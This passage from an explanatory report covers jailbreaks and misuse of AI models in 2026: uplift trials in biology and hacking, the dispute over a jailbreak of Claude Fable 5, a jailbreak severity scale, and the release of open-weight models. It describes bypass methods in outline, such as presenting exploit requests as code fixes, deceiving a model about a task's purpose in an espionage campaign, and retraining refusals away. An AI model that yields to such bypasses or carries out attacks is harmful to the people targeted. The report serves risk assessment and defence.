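The comparison probably exaggerates how much gpt-oss adds, because the rival open-weight models were not retrained. But the retraining of gpt-oss used limited data and simple tools, so a better-equipped attacker might get more out of it. Most of the gain in biology came from removing refusals and adding a browser, which suggests that an attacker with far less than a million dollars could get much of that gain.

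The result applies only to the models available at the time. OpenAI was already treating a newer closed product, ChatGPT Agent, as "High" in biology, and Wallace and colleagues warned that even small open-weight models might eventually reach that level. A model released in late 2026 needs its own test against the models available by then.

### Novices at a computer

Early uplift trials, which compared people with and without a model, mostly asked for written plans or answers. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists a 2025 Anthropic trial in which participants scored 2.53 times as high with Claude Opus 4 as without it, and 1.70 times as high with Claude Sonnet 4. The paper classes these ratios as descriptive, so they don't show how much of the difference was due to chance.

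Among the more detailed studies, a trial of 57 novices by Scale AI, SecureBio and others found the largest effect. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave the novices difficult biology questions and programming tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people from non-scientific backgrounds did some tasks with several leading models and others with only web search. The other 47 had scientific backgrounds and programming experience, and typically did one task each, with or without the models.

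Access to models raised accuracy from about 5 per cent to just over 17 per cent, an increase of about three and a half times. The study's figure of "4.16× more accurate" is an odds ratio, which compares the number of right answers for each wrong one with and without access. Its 95 per cent interval runs from 2.63 to 6.87, so the increase is unlikely to be due to chance.

On a test of practical virology, novices scored 5.1 per cent without language models and 27.7 per cent with them, while experts using the internet scored 22.2 per cent. However, novices made poor use of the models. On a molecular biology test, they scored 25.3 per cent with models, while the best model scored 49.2 per cent alone. That gap is much larger than the average jailbreak tax on the strongest Claude models.

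On one long virology task, participants scored 53.4 per cent with models and 58.2 per cent without them. Zhang and colleagues had given everyone the key scientific paper for the task, and think this may have removed much of the advantage of using a model. Some model refusals and a missing part of the instructions also affected the result.

The commercial safeguards were on, and 89.6 per cent of participants with models gave no sign of difficulty in getting past them. The study's abstract describes this as participants reporting "little difficulty", which is a stronger claim. The figure can't be read as a jailbreak success rate, because many of the questions were not openly harmful and participants who wrote nothing about safeguards may never have triggered them.

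A later trial by the AI company Reflection compared its own Beam model with the rival Kimi K3 by asking novices to use one of them to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says specialists had identified 14 elements of a workable plan, but nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. The company concluded that neither model materially helped novices. The trial had a small sample and one outlier, so it is too weak to support that conclusion, but it also gives no evidence of a large difference between the models.

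### Novices in a laboratory

A model's good answers may not lead to good laboratory work. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. That summer, the nonprofit Active Site tested whether such models could help beginners carry out laboratory tasks.

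In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups. Both could use the internet, but only one could use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Over eight weeks, both groups attempted five tasks that represented the steps of making a virus from a known genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as a stand-in. Staff assessed the samples without knowing which group had produced them.

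Participants in the trial used models with their safety classifiers turned off. The trial therefore comes close to showing what a novice could do after a successful jailbreak that did not make the model's answers less accurate.

Four of the 77 people with models (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6 per cent). The difference could easily be due to chance. The 95 per cent interval for the ratio of the first rate to the second runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is consistent with models cutting the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubling it.

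Models showed some signs of helping. The group with models had a higher success rate in four of the five tasks, including growing cells, where 68.8 per cent succeeded against 55.3 per cent in the other group. People in the group with models also got further through the procedures, with higher completion rates on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. A later analysis of all the tasks combined estimated that models raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, but the interval, from 0.74 to 2.62, includes 1, which would mean no effect.

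Hong and colleagues had planned for far more successes. In a separate survey, experts and experienced forecasters had predicted success rates of 12 per cent without models and 27 per cent with them. Because so few people finished, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* says the result gives "some confidence there was not a large effect", which is a fair reading, but the result is weak evidence against a moderate effect.

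*A Threshold Exceedance Framework* lists two smaller laboratory trials from 2025. An eight-person trial by Anthropic found no evidence of uplift, while the results of a ten-person pilot leaned in favour of AI. Both were too small to detect anything but a very large effect.

### Why good test scores did not become good experiments

One explanation is tacit knowledge, the practical skill people learn by doing or watching. Participants in both groups of the Active Site trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show a technique that text can only describe.

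Bad advice was another cause. Hong and colleagues found that models often gave wrong sequences and materials for the DNA assembly task, and beginners could not easily spot the mistakes. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports that SecureBio and the research institute RAND reanalysed the participants' conversations. They confirmed that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, and found that models from 2026 were more accurate.

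This makes the 2025 result a poor guide to current models. Better advice would change little if hands-on skill was the only obstacle, but if wrong advice also held beginners back, newer models may have removed part of that obstacle. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) go further in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, arguing that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. It would take another laboratory trial to show that beginners would now succeed with more accurate advice.

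### Hacking needs different tests

Controlled trials with people are rarer in cybersecurity. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) followed a novice who used AI in security competitions and compared the novice's results with those of entrants in a national challenge. It reports signs of faster progress, but it had no randomly assigned control group, so it can't separate the effect of AI from that of practice or talent. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025) combines automated tests with studies involving experts, so it doesn't measure whether the model helps a beginner.

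Trials with people may matter less for hacking than for biology, because an AI agent can carry out a hacking task itself. OpenAI's jailbreak tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, measured completed hacking tasks and not just advice. But hacking exercises usually lack the defenders and complications of a real network. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that even their hardest simulated networks were simpler than a real company's systems.

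### The steps that remain untested

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns against directly comparing uplift figures from written tests, computer work and laboratory trials, because they measure different abilities. The table shows which steps each kind of study covers.

| Study | Getting past safeguards | Correct answers | Use by a person | Physical work | Comparison without the model |
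|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaderboard, Timm and colleagues | Yes | Only against a scoring guide | No | No | No |
| Jailbreak tax, Nikolić and colleagues | On harmless stand-ins | Yes | No | No | No |
| Jailbreak tax, Zhu and colleagues | In a small filter test | Yes | No | No | No |
| Malicious fine-tuning, Wallace and colleagues | By retraining | Yes | No | No | With other models |
| Computer trial, Zhang and colleagues | Safeguards on, but seldom an obstacle | Yes | Yes | No | With internet access |
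| Laboratory trial, Hong and colleagues | Filters already off | Through the results | Yes | Yes, with a harmless virus | With internet access |

None of these studies had the same people jailbreak a protected model and then use its answers in a laboratory. A beginner might fail to jailbreak the model, or might not notice that the jailbreak made its answers worse.

Active Site also supplied the laboratory and materials, and let participants work on tasks separately. An attacker would have to obtain a laboratory and materials, avoid attracting attention and complete the whole sequence of tasks. Researchers can test more of these steps with harmless substitutes, but they can't ethically test whether someone would go on to make and use a weapon.

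## Jailbreaks and misuse observed in the world

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. Three days later the US government ordered the company to cut off foreign users, because researchers at Amazon had found a way around some of the model's safeguards. Anthropic restored access on 1 July. Both sides accepted that a bypass existed but disagreed about how much it mattered, and the dispute led Anthropic to propose a scale for rating jailbreaks.

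### What Amazon's researchers found

The fullest account is Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic considers better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted partners could use it, for defensive work. Fable 5 was for everyone else. In the month before launch, Anthropic doubled the number of people working on its safeguards by moving staff from other teams.

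Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the technique amounted to an ordinary request to fix faulty code.

Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, gave a similar description after Anthropic showed her the White House's report on the jailbreak. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, quotes an interview in which she said that IT experts had asked Fable to help find and patch bugs. Fable had refused at least one direct request to review deliberately insecure code. Moussouris said Anthropic was not paying her, though it did choose to show her the report.

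Neither of Anthropic's accounts includes how much time or money Amazon's researchers spent on this jailbreak, so nobody can compare those amounts with FAR.AI's prices or AISI's hours. If the technique was as simple as Anthropic describes, it probably took little time or money.

### The order and the reasons for it

Anthropic received the directive at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June. It barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order an escalation in the use of export controls on advanced AI.

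Anthropic says the letter did not explain the national security concern in any detail, so what is known of the government's reasons comes mostly from press reports and officials' remarks. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, lists a warning from Amazon chief executive Andy Jassy, worries about unauthorised Chinese access, and fears of cyberattacks. Jassy reportedly told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that Amazon's researchers had obtained information from Fable 5 "that could be used in cyberattacks".

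David Sacks, formerly President Trump's chief adviser on AI, defended the order. According to Spokes Wiki's *US export-control ban on Anthropic models (June 2026)*, he said that a "highly credible trusted partner" had found a jailbreak with harmful uses, and that officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it. Sacks alleges that Amodei refused. By his account, the government acted because the company would not fix the flaw, which is easier to defend than a ban over the flaw alone.

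Anthropic's account is different. IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide* reports that Amodei argued in several calls with senior officials that Amazon had found only a narrow bypass. A source familiar with the company said Anthropic had 90 minutes to withdraw the model and had heard nothing beforehand about a national security threat. Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence. The accounts conflict on how much warning the company received, and the published statements do not resolve the conflict.

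A ban on foreign nationals is also an odd remedy for a jailbreak, because Americans can use the same technique. The ban better fits the reported worry about Chinese access, so the jailbreak may have been only part of the reason for it.

### Whether weaker models could do the same

Anthropic's main defence was a comparison with other models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, all less capable than Fable 5, could find the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic also gave the exploit demonstration to eight models, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, and all eight could reproduce it. The comparison directly tests marginal risk, meaning the risk Fable 5 adds beyond that of other models, at least for these outputs.

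The comparison covers only what appeared in Amazon's report. Anthropic described the vulnerabilities as simple and previously known, and easy problems reveal little difference between a strong model and a weaker one. On harder problems, the same technique might have failed, or it might have produced something that Haiku 4.5 could not. Anthropic also chose and ran the tests itself, and it had an obvious interest in the result.

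Its description of the exploit code is open to question too. The statement of 12 June mentioned only the discovery of minor vulnerabilities. The account of 30 June added the exploit demonstration, but still called the whole episode routine defensive work. Two days after that, Anthropic published a list of what Fable 5's filters should block, which sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups:

| Group | Example | Intended treatment |
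|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Developing exploits, testing a network by attacking it | Block |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large share as a safety margin |
| Benign | Debugging, fixing known flaws | Allow, apart from false alarms |

The vulnerabilities in Amazon's report fit the low-risk group, but the exploit code seems to belong in the high-risk group, since Anthropic says it blocks the automatic generation of exploits. The filters therefore appear to have missed something they were designed to stop, even if an attacker would have gained nothing from it.

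Other critics thought the government had overreacted. Willison argued on 16 June that officials without technical knowledge had heard for months about models that could "craft cyber attacks", and now seemed ready to ban any model that helps people secure their code. Defenders have to find a program's flaws before they can fix them, so a filter that blocks all searches for flaws also blocks defenders. Anthropic said that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would halt nearly all new releases, because every company's safeguards are vulnerable to them.

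### The repair

Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. Anthropic says that in the few remaining cases, the answer may not contain enough detail to help an attacker. The figure covers only this technique, not others that might exploit the same weakness. The new filter also raises more false alarms during ordinary programming.

When the filter blocks a request, Fable 5 passes it to Claude Opus 4.8 and notifies the user. But Opus 4.8 is one of the models that could find the same vulnerabilities. The fix therefore restricts access to capabilities that Fable 5 has and Opus 4.8 lacks, but may do little to keep users from getting the disputed answers. This makes sense if the safeguards are meant to limit marginal risk, but it would be strange if the answers were dangerous in themselves.

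The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that tests AI models, had examined both the new safeguards and the old ones that had prompted the ban, and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong".

Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model. Lutnick reportedly wrote in a letter that the company had agreed to look for security risks, cooperate on future releases and tell the government about malicious activity. Anthropic also promised government testers earlier access to new models and their safeguards. On 26 June, OpenAI announced that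 it was limiting the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, again at the government's request.

### Other claims about the same model

Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) took the view that the restrictions on cyberattacks had failed almost at once. Besides Amazon's reported bypass, a well-known jailbreaker had claimed success soon after the launch, using several AI agents to work on the prompts. According to OffSeq's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic replied that the jailbreaker's method was not a real jailbreak because it had not got past the separate filters for the most dangerous subjects.

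Both sides could be right. A prompt may stop a model from refusing while the filters still catch any answer that matters. Whether the attacker gained anything then depends on the answers that got through, and a screenshot of a compliant reply is seldom enough to tell.

0DIN, a company that pays for reports of jailbreaks, says in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* that 11 jailbreaks already in its catalogue worked on Fable 5, compared with 130 on Claude Opus 4.7. The lower count is encouraging because it suggests that most known techniques had stopped working. But an attacker needs only one of the 11, and the count does not show how harmful the answers were. 0DIN calls 11 a minimum because Anthropic suspended access before testing was finished.

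None of these findings was a universal jailbreak. Anthropic said on 30 June that nobody had found one for Fable 5, and *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reported a month later that FAR.AI's search had not found one either.

### A scale for severity

In the dispute over Fable 5, the company and the government had no common way to rate a jailbreak's severity. Software security has for years used the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) to rate the severity of flaws. Anthropic's draft equivalent for jailbreaks, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below it.

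The level depends on four measures.

| Measure | What raises the score | What lowers it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The answers match an expert's work or greatly speed up experts | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same |
| Breadth | One technique works on many targets and kinds of attack | It works on only a single vulnerability |
| Ease of weaponisation | It works on the first or second try | It takes skilled prompting and many retries |
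| Discoverability | The technique is already public | It takes months of specialist work to find, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret |

Assessors add the four scores to get a provisional level. If capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is CJS-0, whatever its other properties. Otherwise, they can raise the provisional level but not lower it. They might raise it if, for example, a narrow jailbreak revealed a serious new flaw in widely used software or the developer had no quick way to block the technique.

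*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes an example from Anthropic that shows how cost affects a jailbreak's score. Somebody publishes a prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour across many hacking tasks, which rates CJS-4. Everyone after the first person gets the prompt for free, so its discoverability is high. The prompt also covers a whole project, so the attacker doesn't have to pay for a new jailbreak at each step.

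The same prompt would rate lower while it was still secret, even though the model would behave the same way. The rating therefore describes a jailbreak at a particular time, and somebody has to keep updating it.

Reproducibility counts mainly towards ease of weaponisation, where a jailbreak that needs many retries scores lower than one that works by the second try. But a program can run the retries unattended, often for a few dollars, so a scale based on human effort could underrate an unreliable jailbreak that is easy to automate. None of the four measures covers the risk of losing an account, which would make retries more expensive.

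Unreliable answers count separately, under capability gain. The score falls if a jailbroken model gives many wrong answers and only an expert can pick out the right ones, because the attacker still has to supply the expertise. The jailbreak tax would therefore lower a rating, though less for stronger models if Zhu and colleagues are right.

### Who chooses the baseline

Capability gain is the most contentious measure because it depends on what else is available. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw before then would have been rated severe. Every scanner can now detect it, so a jailbreak that produced the same answer today would be rated CJS-0.

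By the same reasoning, Amazon's jailbreak would apparently rate CJS-0 if Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is correct, regardless of the other three measures. Anyone who doubted the comparison, or thought the technique would work on harder problems, could reach a much higher rating. Both sides would have seen from the scale that they were arguing about capability gain, though this would not have ended the argument in June.

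Who rates the severity of a jailbreak also matters. AI Frontiers criticizes developers for disputing the severity of jailbreaks reported to them, deciding alone when to update their safeguards, and not guaranteeing that they will act on a finding. A developer that does its own rating can also make a reported jailbreak look minor by choosing a capable rival model as the baseline. An outside assessor could rerun the comparison if the developer shared the prompts and answers.

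The baseline can also shift. Each poorly protected model that reaches the market makes the next jailbreak look less serious, because the same help is already available elsewhere. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* raised this cumulative problem with marginal risk. Low ratings are useful for deciding what to fix first, but attackers' capabilities could grow steadily even if each new jailbreak is rated low.

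The idea of rating jailbreaks has since spread beyond Anthropic, which drafted its scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, proposed a rating system modelled on CVSS. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the system grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which closely resemble three of Anthropic's measures.

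### Misuse with the safeguards on

The people who found the Fable 5 jailbreak reported it, but companies investigating their own users have found some who intended harm. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude in a large espionage campaign whose targets included government agencies and technology companies. Claude carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, including finding vulnerabilities, moving through networks and extracting data.

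The attackers bypassed safeguards that were in force. Penligent's *Claude Jailbreak Risk Has Moved Beyond Chat* reports that they deceived the model about the purpose of the work and had roughly 30 targets. This was a jailbreak by the broad definition, and it kept working through long, practical tasks, which most laboratory tests do not require. It is also strong evidence that jailbreaks can do more than produce embarrassing screenshots.

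The campaign is weaker evidence about cost. A state-sponsored group can pay for skilled staff and replace closed accounts, so its success does not show that a beginner could have done the same. The figure of 80 to 90 per cent describes how the attackers divided the work between people and the model, and does not measure uplift. A group that could have broken into the same organisations by hand would produce the same figure, even if the model mainly saved it time and wages. In an earlier case, which Anthropic called "vibe hacking", people directed much more of the operation themselves.

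Some misuse may never trigger a refusal. The Center for AI Safety reports that in mid-2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese company Alibaba of trying to extract Claude's capabilities through almost 29 million exchanges. Someone who wants to copy a model's abilities can learn a great deal from ordinary questions, which refusal training does not teach the model to decline. Only monitoring across accounts is likely to reveal the pattern. If the accusation is accurate, detection and bans evidently did not prevent a very large number of queries, about five times the number of messages in Gray Swan's tracker.

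### Misuse with no safeguards to bypass

People who run an altered open-weight model leave no such trail. As Volkov observed, ready-made copies can appear within weeks of a model's release.

The number of such copies is a poor measure of misuse. One altered model can appear in many compressed versions, and one person may download several of them. Download counts also miss copies that people later pass to one another. Even a precise count would show only that the means of misuse are available, and many users presumably want fiction, frank medical information or fewer false refusals.

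Most publicly documented misuse involves the models with the most safeguards, because the companies that publish cases are those that host models and investigate their customers. Someone comparing companies by the number of published incidents could easily conclude that the company that monitors its customers most closely has the most dangerous product.

### What nobody observes

The number of known cases depends partly on the share of misuse a company detects. If it detects one case in ten, 20 known cases imply about 200 in total, but if it detects one in a thousand, they imply about 20,000. Outsiders cannot estimate that share from the 20 cases alone, and the company may not be able to either. A rise in reported cases can therefore mean more misuse or better detection.

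Attackers who succeed quickly are probably harder to catch than those who fail repeatedly, because they send fewer suspicious requests. Records may also expire before they reveal a project spread over many months. Anthropic, for example, keeps data from Fable 5's customers for 30 days to study jailbreaks.

Deterred attempts are even harder to count. Some people give up after a refusal, and others never try because they expect a ban. The number of blocked requests does not measure deterrence, since Fable 5's filters deliberately block many harmless requests. A programmer whose debugging request is blocked and a thief who abandons a plan can look the same in the log. Without an estimate of deterrence, a list of successful jailbreaks makes safeguards look less useful than they are.

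A case record cannot show what the attacker would have done without the model. Anthropic's test of the Amazon outputs suggests that investigators could partly address this by giving the requests from a real case to older models, or by comparing the answers with search engine results. That would show whether the same information was available elsewhere, but not whether the attacker would have found it, understood it or bothered to continue.

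## Does cheap bypass mean proliferation?

Case records can't show whether jailbreaks give dangerous abilities to people who would otherwise lack them. People who think that they do usually argue from several premises:

1. It is cheap to bypass a model's safeguards.
2. Other people can repeat a bypass once somebody has found it.
3. The ability behind the safeguards is dangerous and scarce.
4. Some people who would misuse that ability have no other way to get it.

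If all four premises are true of the same model, the ability spreads to those people. The conclusion doesn't follow if each premise is true only of some model. For example, the models that are easy to bypass may be too weak to be dangerous, while the dangerous ones are hard to bypass.

### Cheap to bypass, easy to share

Bypass is clearly cheap for open-weight models. Removing refusal from a large model cost a few dollars by 2024, and some recent models barely need it. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the hacking or sensitive biology tasks in an evaluation by the nonprofit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. In UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), DeepSeek-V4-Pro occasionally refused hacking tasks, but the testers got past this by retrying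 a few times. Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of AISI's hacking tasks, so the testers did not have to jailbreak it (Martin, 2026, *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*).

This seems to contradict FAR.AI's tests, in which DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K3.1 Pro refused nearly every direct harmful request. The results probably differ because FAR.AI asked openly for harmful help, while AISI set exercises on simulated systems, which resemble a security professional's ordinary work. Refusal training may therefore offer little protection against misuse for hacking, even before anyone tampers with it.

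Z.ai took more care with its next model, GLM-5.3. It held back the weights for a time on safety grounds, which a researcher at the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI believed no Chinese developer had publicly done before. According to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), the company also screened risky requests, monitored use, and trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Someone who downloads the model can run it without the screening and monitoring, leaving only the training. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports simulated tests by researchers at Anthropic, which sells a competing product. Using simple techniques, they got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time, while the same attacks failed on Claude with its safeguards on.

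The money and time needed to jailbreak a hosted model depend on the company. FAR.AI's estimates for a universal jailbreak ranged from $58 to more than $14,000, and AISI's specialists have needed anywhere from minutes to many hours.

Open-weight and hosted models differ more in how well a bypass can be shared than in how much it costs. An altered copy of an open-weight model keeps working for everyone who has it, while a jailbreak for a hosted model works only until the company fixes the weakness, and only from accounts the company hasn't closed.

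### Dangerous and scarce

The evidence of danger is strongest for hacking. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) tested GLM-5.3 on the Firefox browser. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, publishes security fixes before they reach users, and the model used these fixes to develop attacks on people who did not have them yet. The attacks worked against six recent releases, at a computing cost of about $1,000 per release. Loading a web page would have been enough to let an attacker read a victim's files and steal their saved passwords.

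In December 2026, AISI found that Kimi K3.1 Pro did about as well at attacking three simulated company networks as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had restricted to trusted partners. Each successful attack by Kimi cost about $42 to run. The testers spent nothing on bypass, so this is close to the full cost, apart from the labour of setting up the attack.

UK AISI said in July that its simulated networks, unlike well-defended real ones, had no active defenders and no penalties for setting off alarms. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the networks in the December test had stronger security measures and that neither model completed the hardest of them.

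The evidence is weaker for biology. In a trial, mid-2025 models did not clearly help novices in the laboratory, and nobody has published a similar trial with late-2026 models.

Jailbreaking a hosted model gives an attacker something new only if that model can do things that the best open-weight model, which anyone can download, can't. Hosted models still have a lead. On a cybersecurity index from the research group Epoch AI, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored 171 in October 2026, compared with 160 for the open-weight GLM-5.3 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The scarce abilities are therefore mostly behind safeguards that cost more to bypass, while the abilities that are cheapest to reach are already widely available. But the Firefox experiment suggests that the widely available abilities are enough to cause serious harm.

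### People without other means

The last premise concerns people, so tests of models can't establish it. A state intelligence service has its own hackers, and a chemist who wants to make a poison may not need advice. The premise fits people with bad intentions and little expertise, and some evidence suggests they are interested in jailbreaking. AI Frontiers cites reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking to get help with weapons and plan attacks, and that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks. Some former Boko Haram members told researchers they would be willing to use chemical or biological weapons.

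These reports show demand, and they suggest that safeguards are an obstacle, since people are being trained to defeat them. They don't show how much the answers helped. In *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, Casper, Kamachee and colleagues (2026) note that AI companies and government institutes now treat a major AI-enabled terrorist attack as a credible concern. They examine how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to one, and make nine falsifiable predictions.

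"Other means" also includes other models. Someone who can run GLM-5.3 has an alternative to jailbreaking a hosted model with the same ability, though running a large open-weight model requires suitable hardware, rented or owned. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a finding from August 2025 that models small enough for a home computer match the best models within a year or less. Someone who wants complete privacy and has only a home computer is therefore further behind the best models than someone who can rent processors.

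### Release as the decision that matters

Gade and colleagues, who retrained Llama 2-Chat for less than $200, wrote that safety fine-tuning is "ineffective at preventing misuse" once anyone can download the weights. They expected later models to be much more capable of causing harm at scale, and said it was essential for developers to take retraining into account when deciding whether to publish weights.

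This position is strong because it doesn't depend on the quality of any particular safeguard. A developer who plans to publish weights should ask what the model could do with its refusals removed, because somebody will remove them. If those capabilities are unacceptable, better refusal training won't help. For a model that is acceptable without refusals, refusal training is a convenience for ordinary users. OpenAI followed the same reasoning when it tested gpt-oss with malicious fine-tuning before release.

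Later research qualifies this position. Filtering dangerous material out of the pretraining data withstood far more retraining than refusal did, so the weights can contain some protection. The position also does not address which abilities are too dangerous to release. Gade and colleagues showed that Llama 2-Chat's refusals were easy to remove, but did not show that the underlying model could do much damage.

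### What a release adds

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Sayash Kapoor, Arvind Narayanan and colleagues argue that what matters is marginal risk, the risk open models add to what already exists. An assessor has to identify a specific threat, describe how serious it is without open models and how well existing defences cope, and then show what the open model changes. The assessor also has to consider how easily people could defend against that change and state the uncertainties. They found that much of the research on misuse of open models at the time skipped some of these steps, usually the comparison with what people could already do.

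They also argue that the best place for a defence is often outside the model. A scammer's email, for example, has to get past the mail provider's filter, and the browser and operating system may then block whatever it delivers. In *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor add that a model asked for a persuasive email lacks the context to distinguish marketing from fraud, because the difference lies in what the user does with the email. Better refusal training can't supply that context, but a mail provider can see that the same message went to a million strangers.

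This is a good argument against treating a high attack success rate as proof of danger. It works less well for harms with no strong downstream defence. Mail filters can block scam emails, but no equivalent filter exists for a pathogen after its release.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warned that small increases can also add up. If ten successive releases each raise the existing risk by 7 per cent, the total nearly doubles. Comparing each new model with the risk at a fixed date would reveal this, but it would also blame the latest developer for increases that earlier developers caused.

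Models in late 2026 are also far more capable than those Kapoor and colleagues wrote about in 2024. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found GLM-5.2's hacking ability similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, one of the leading closed models of February 2026. Kapoor and colleagues' method still applies, but an assessor who follows it today could reach a different answer for hacking than in 2024.

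### Layered safeguards and the weakest model

Companies that host their models argue that safeguards are worthwhile if they make misuse expensive enough, even if nobody can make it impossible. Anthropic's version of the argument is about gaining time for defenders. In April 2026, it limited the release of Claude Mythos Preview to trusted defenders, "giving them a head start" over attackers with similar models, as Fasano and colleagues put it. The defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Five months after the release, Fasano and colleagues wrote that similar models had arrived.

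FAR.AI agrees that strong safeguards are possible, since its testers found no universal jailbreak for two of the four models on its leaderboard. But it draws a less comfortable conclusion about the industry, which the subtitle of *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* puts as "Frontier AI Is Only as Safe as Its Weakest Model". An attacker has no reason to use the best-defended model if another will do. The price of help with a task is therefore

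price of help = the lowest value of (bypass cost + running cost) among models that can do the task

Ignoring running costs, the cheapest bypass for a task that all four leaderboard models can do is $58, with Grok 4.5. It would still be $58 if Anthropic made Claude Fable 5 ten times harder to break. If Z.ai or Moonshot AI, the developer of Kimi, publishes a model that can do the task and doesn't refuse, the bypass cost falls to zero and the safeguards of all four companies stop affecting the price.

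If Claude Fable 5 is the only model that can do a task, how hard it is to misuse for that task depends on its own safeguards. "Only as safe as its weakest model" therefore holds only for tasks the weakest model can do. It also depends on attackers knowing which models have weak safeguards and being willing to switch, which is probably true of organised criminals and less true of an impulsive teenager. A company's safeguards can stop an impulsive person even when a determined one would switch to another model.

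Uren (2026) took the argument further in a cybersecurity newsletter, under the heading "Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot". The Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) had just warned that AI was making cyber threats faster and more sophisticated. Uren interpreted this to mean that the agencies no longer thought anyone could restrict strong hacking abilities to well-meaning users. The later results for GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro support this view for the abilities models had in spring 2026, but the safeguards on newer hosted models still cover anything more those models can do.

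### The case for openness

UK AISI warns about the risks of releasing model weights but also lists the benefits to users. They can run an open-weight model without sending data to its developer, adapt it to a particular task, and rely on it without the company changing or withdrawing it. Some safety research, including work by the institute's own staff, requires access to the weights. Most of the experiments on removing refusal, and many of the replication studies, would have been impossible or much harder on hosted models.

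Competition brings prices down, and the savings are available to attackers too. On tasks that both models solved every time, Claude Opus 4.5 cost AISI $12.50 per task, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro cost an estimated $0.28. The newsletter Interconnects describes "incredible cost-reductions" once an openly licensed model can do a given job, although its author still pays for the best closed model.

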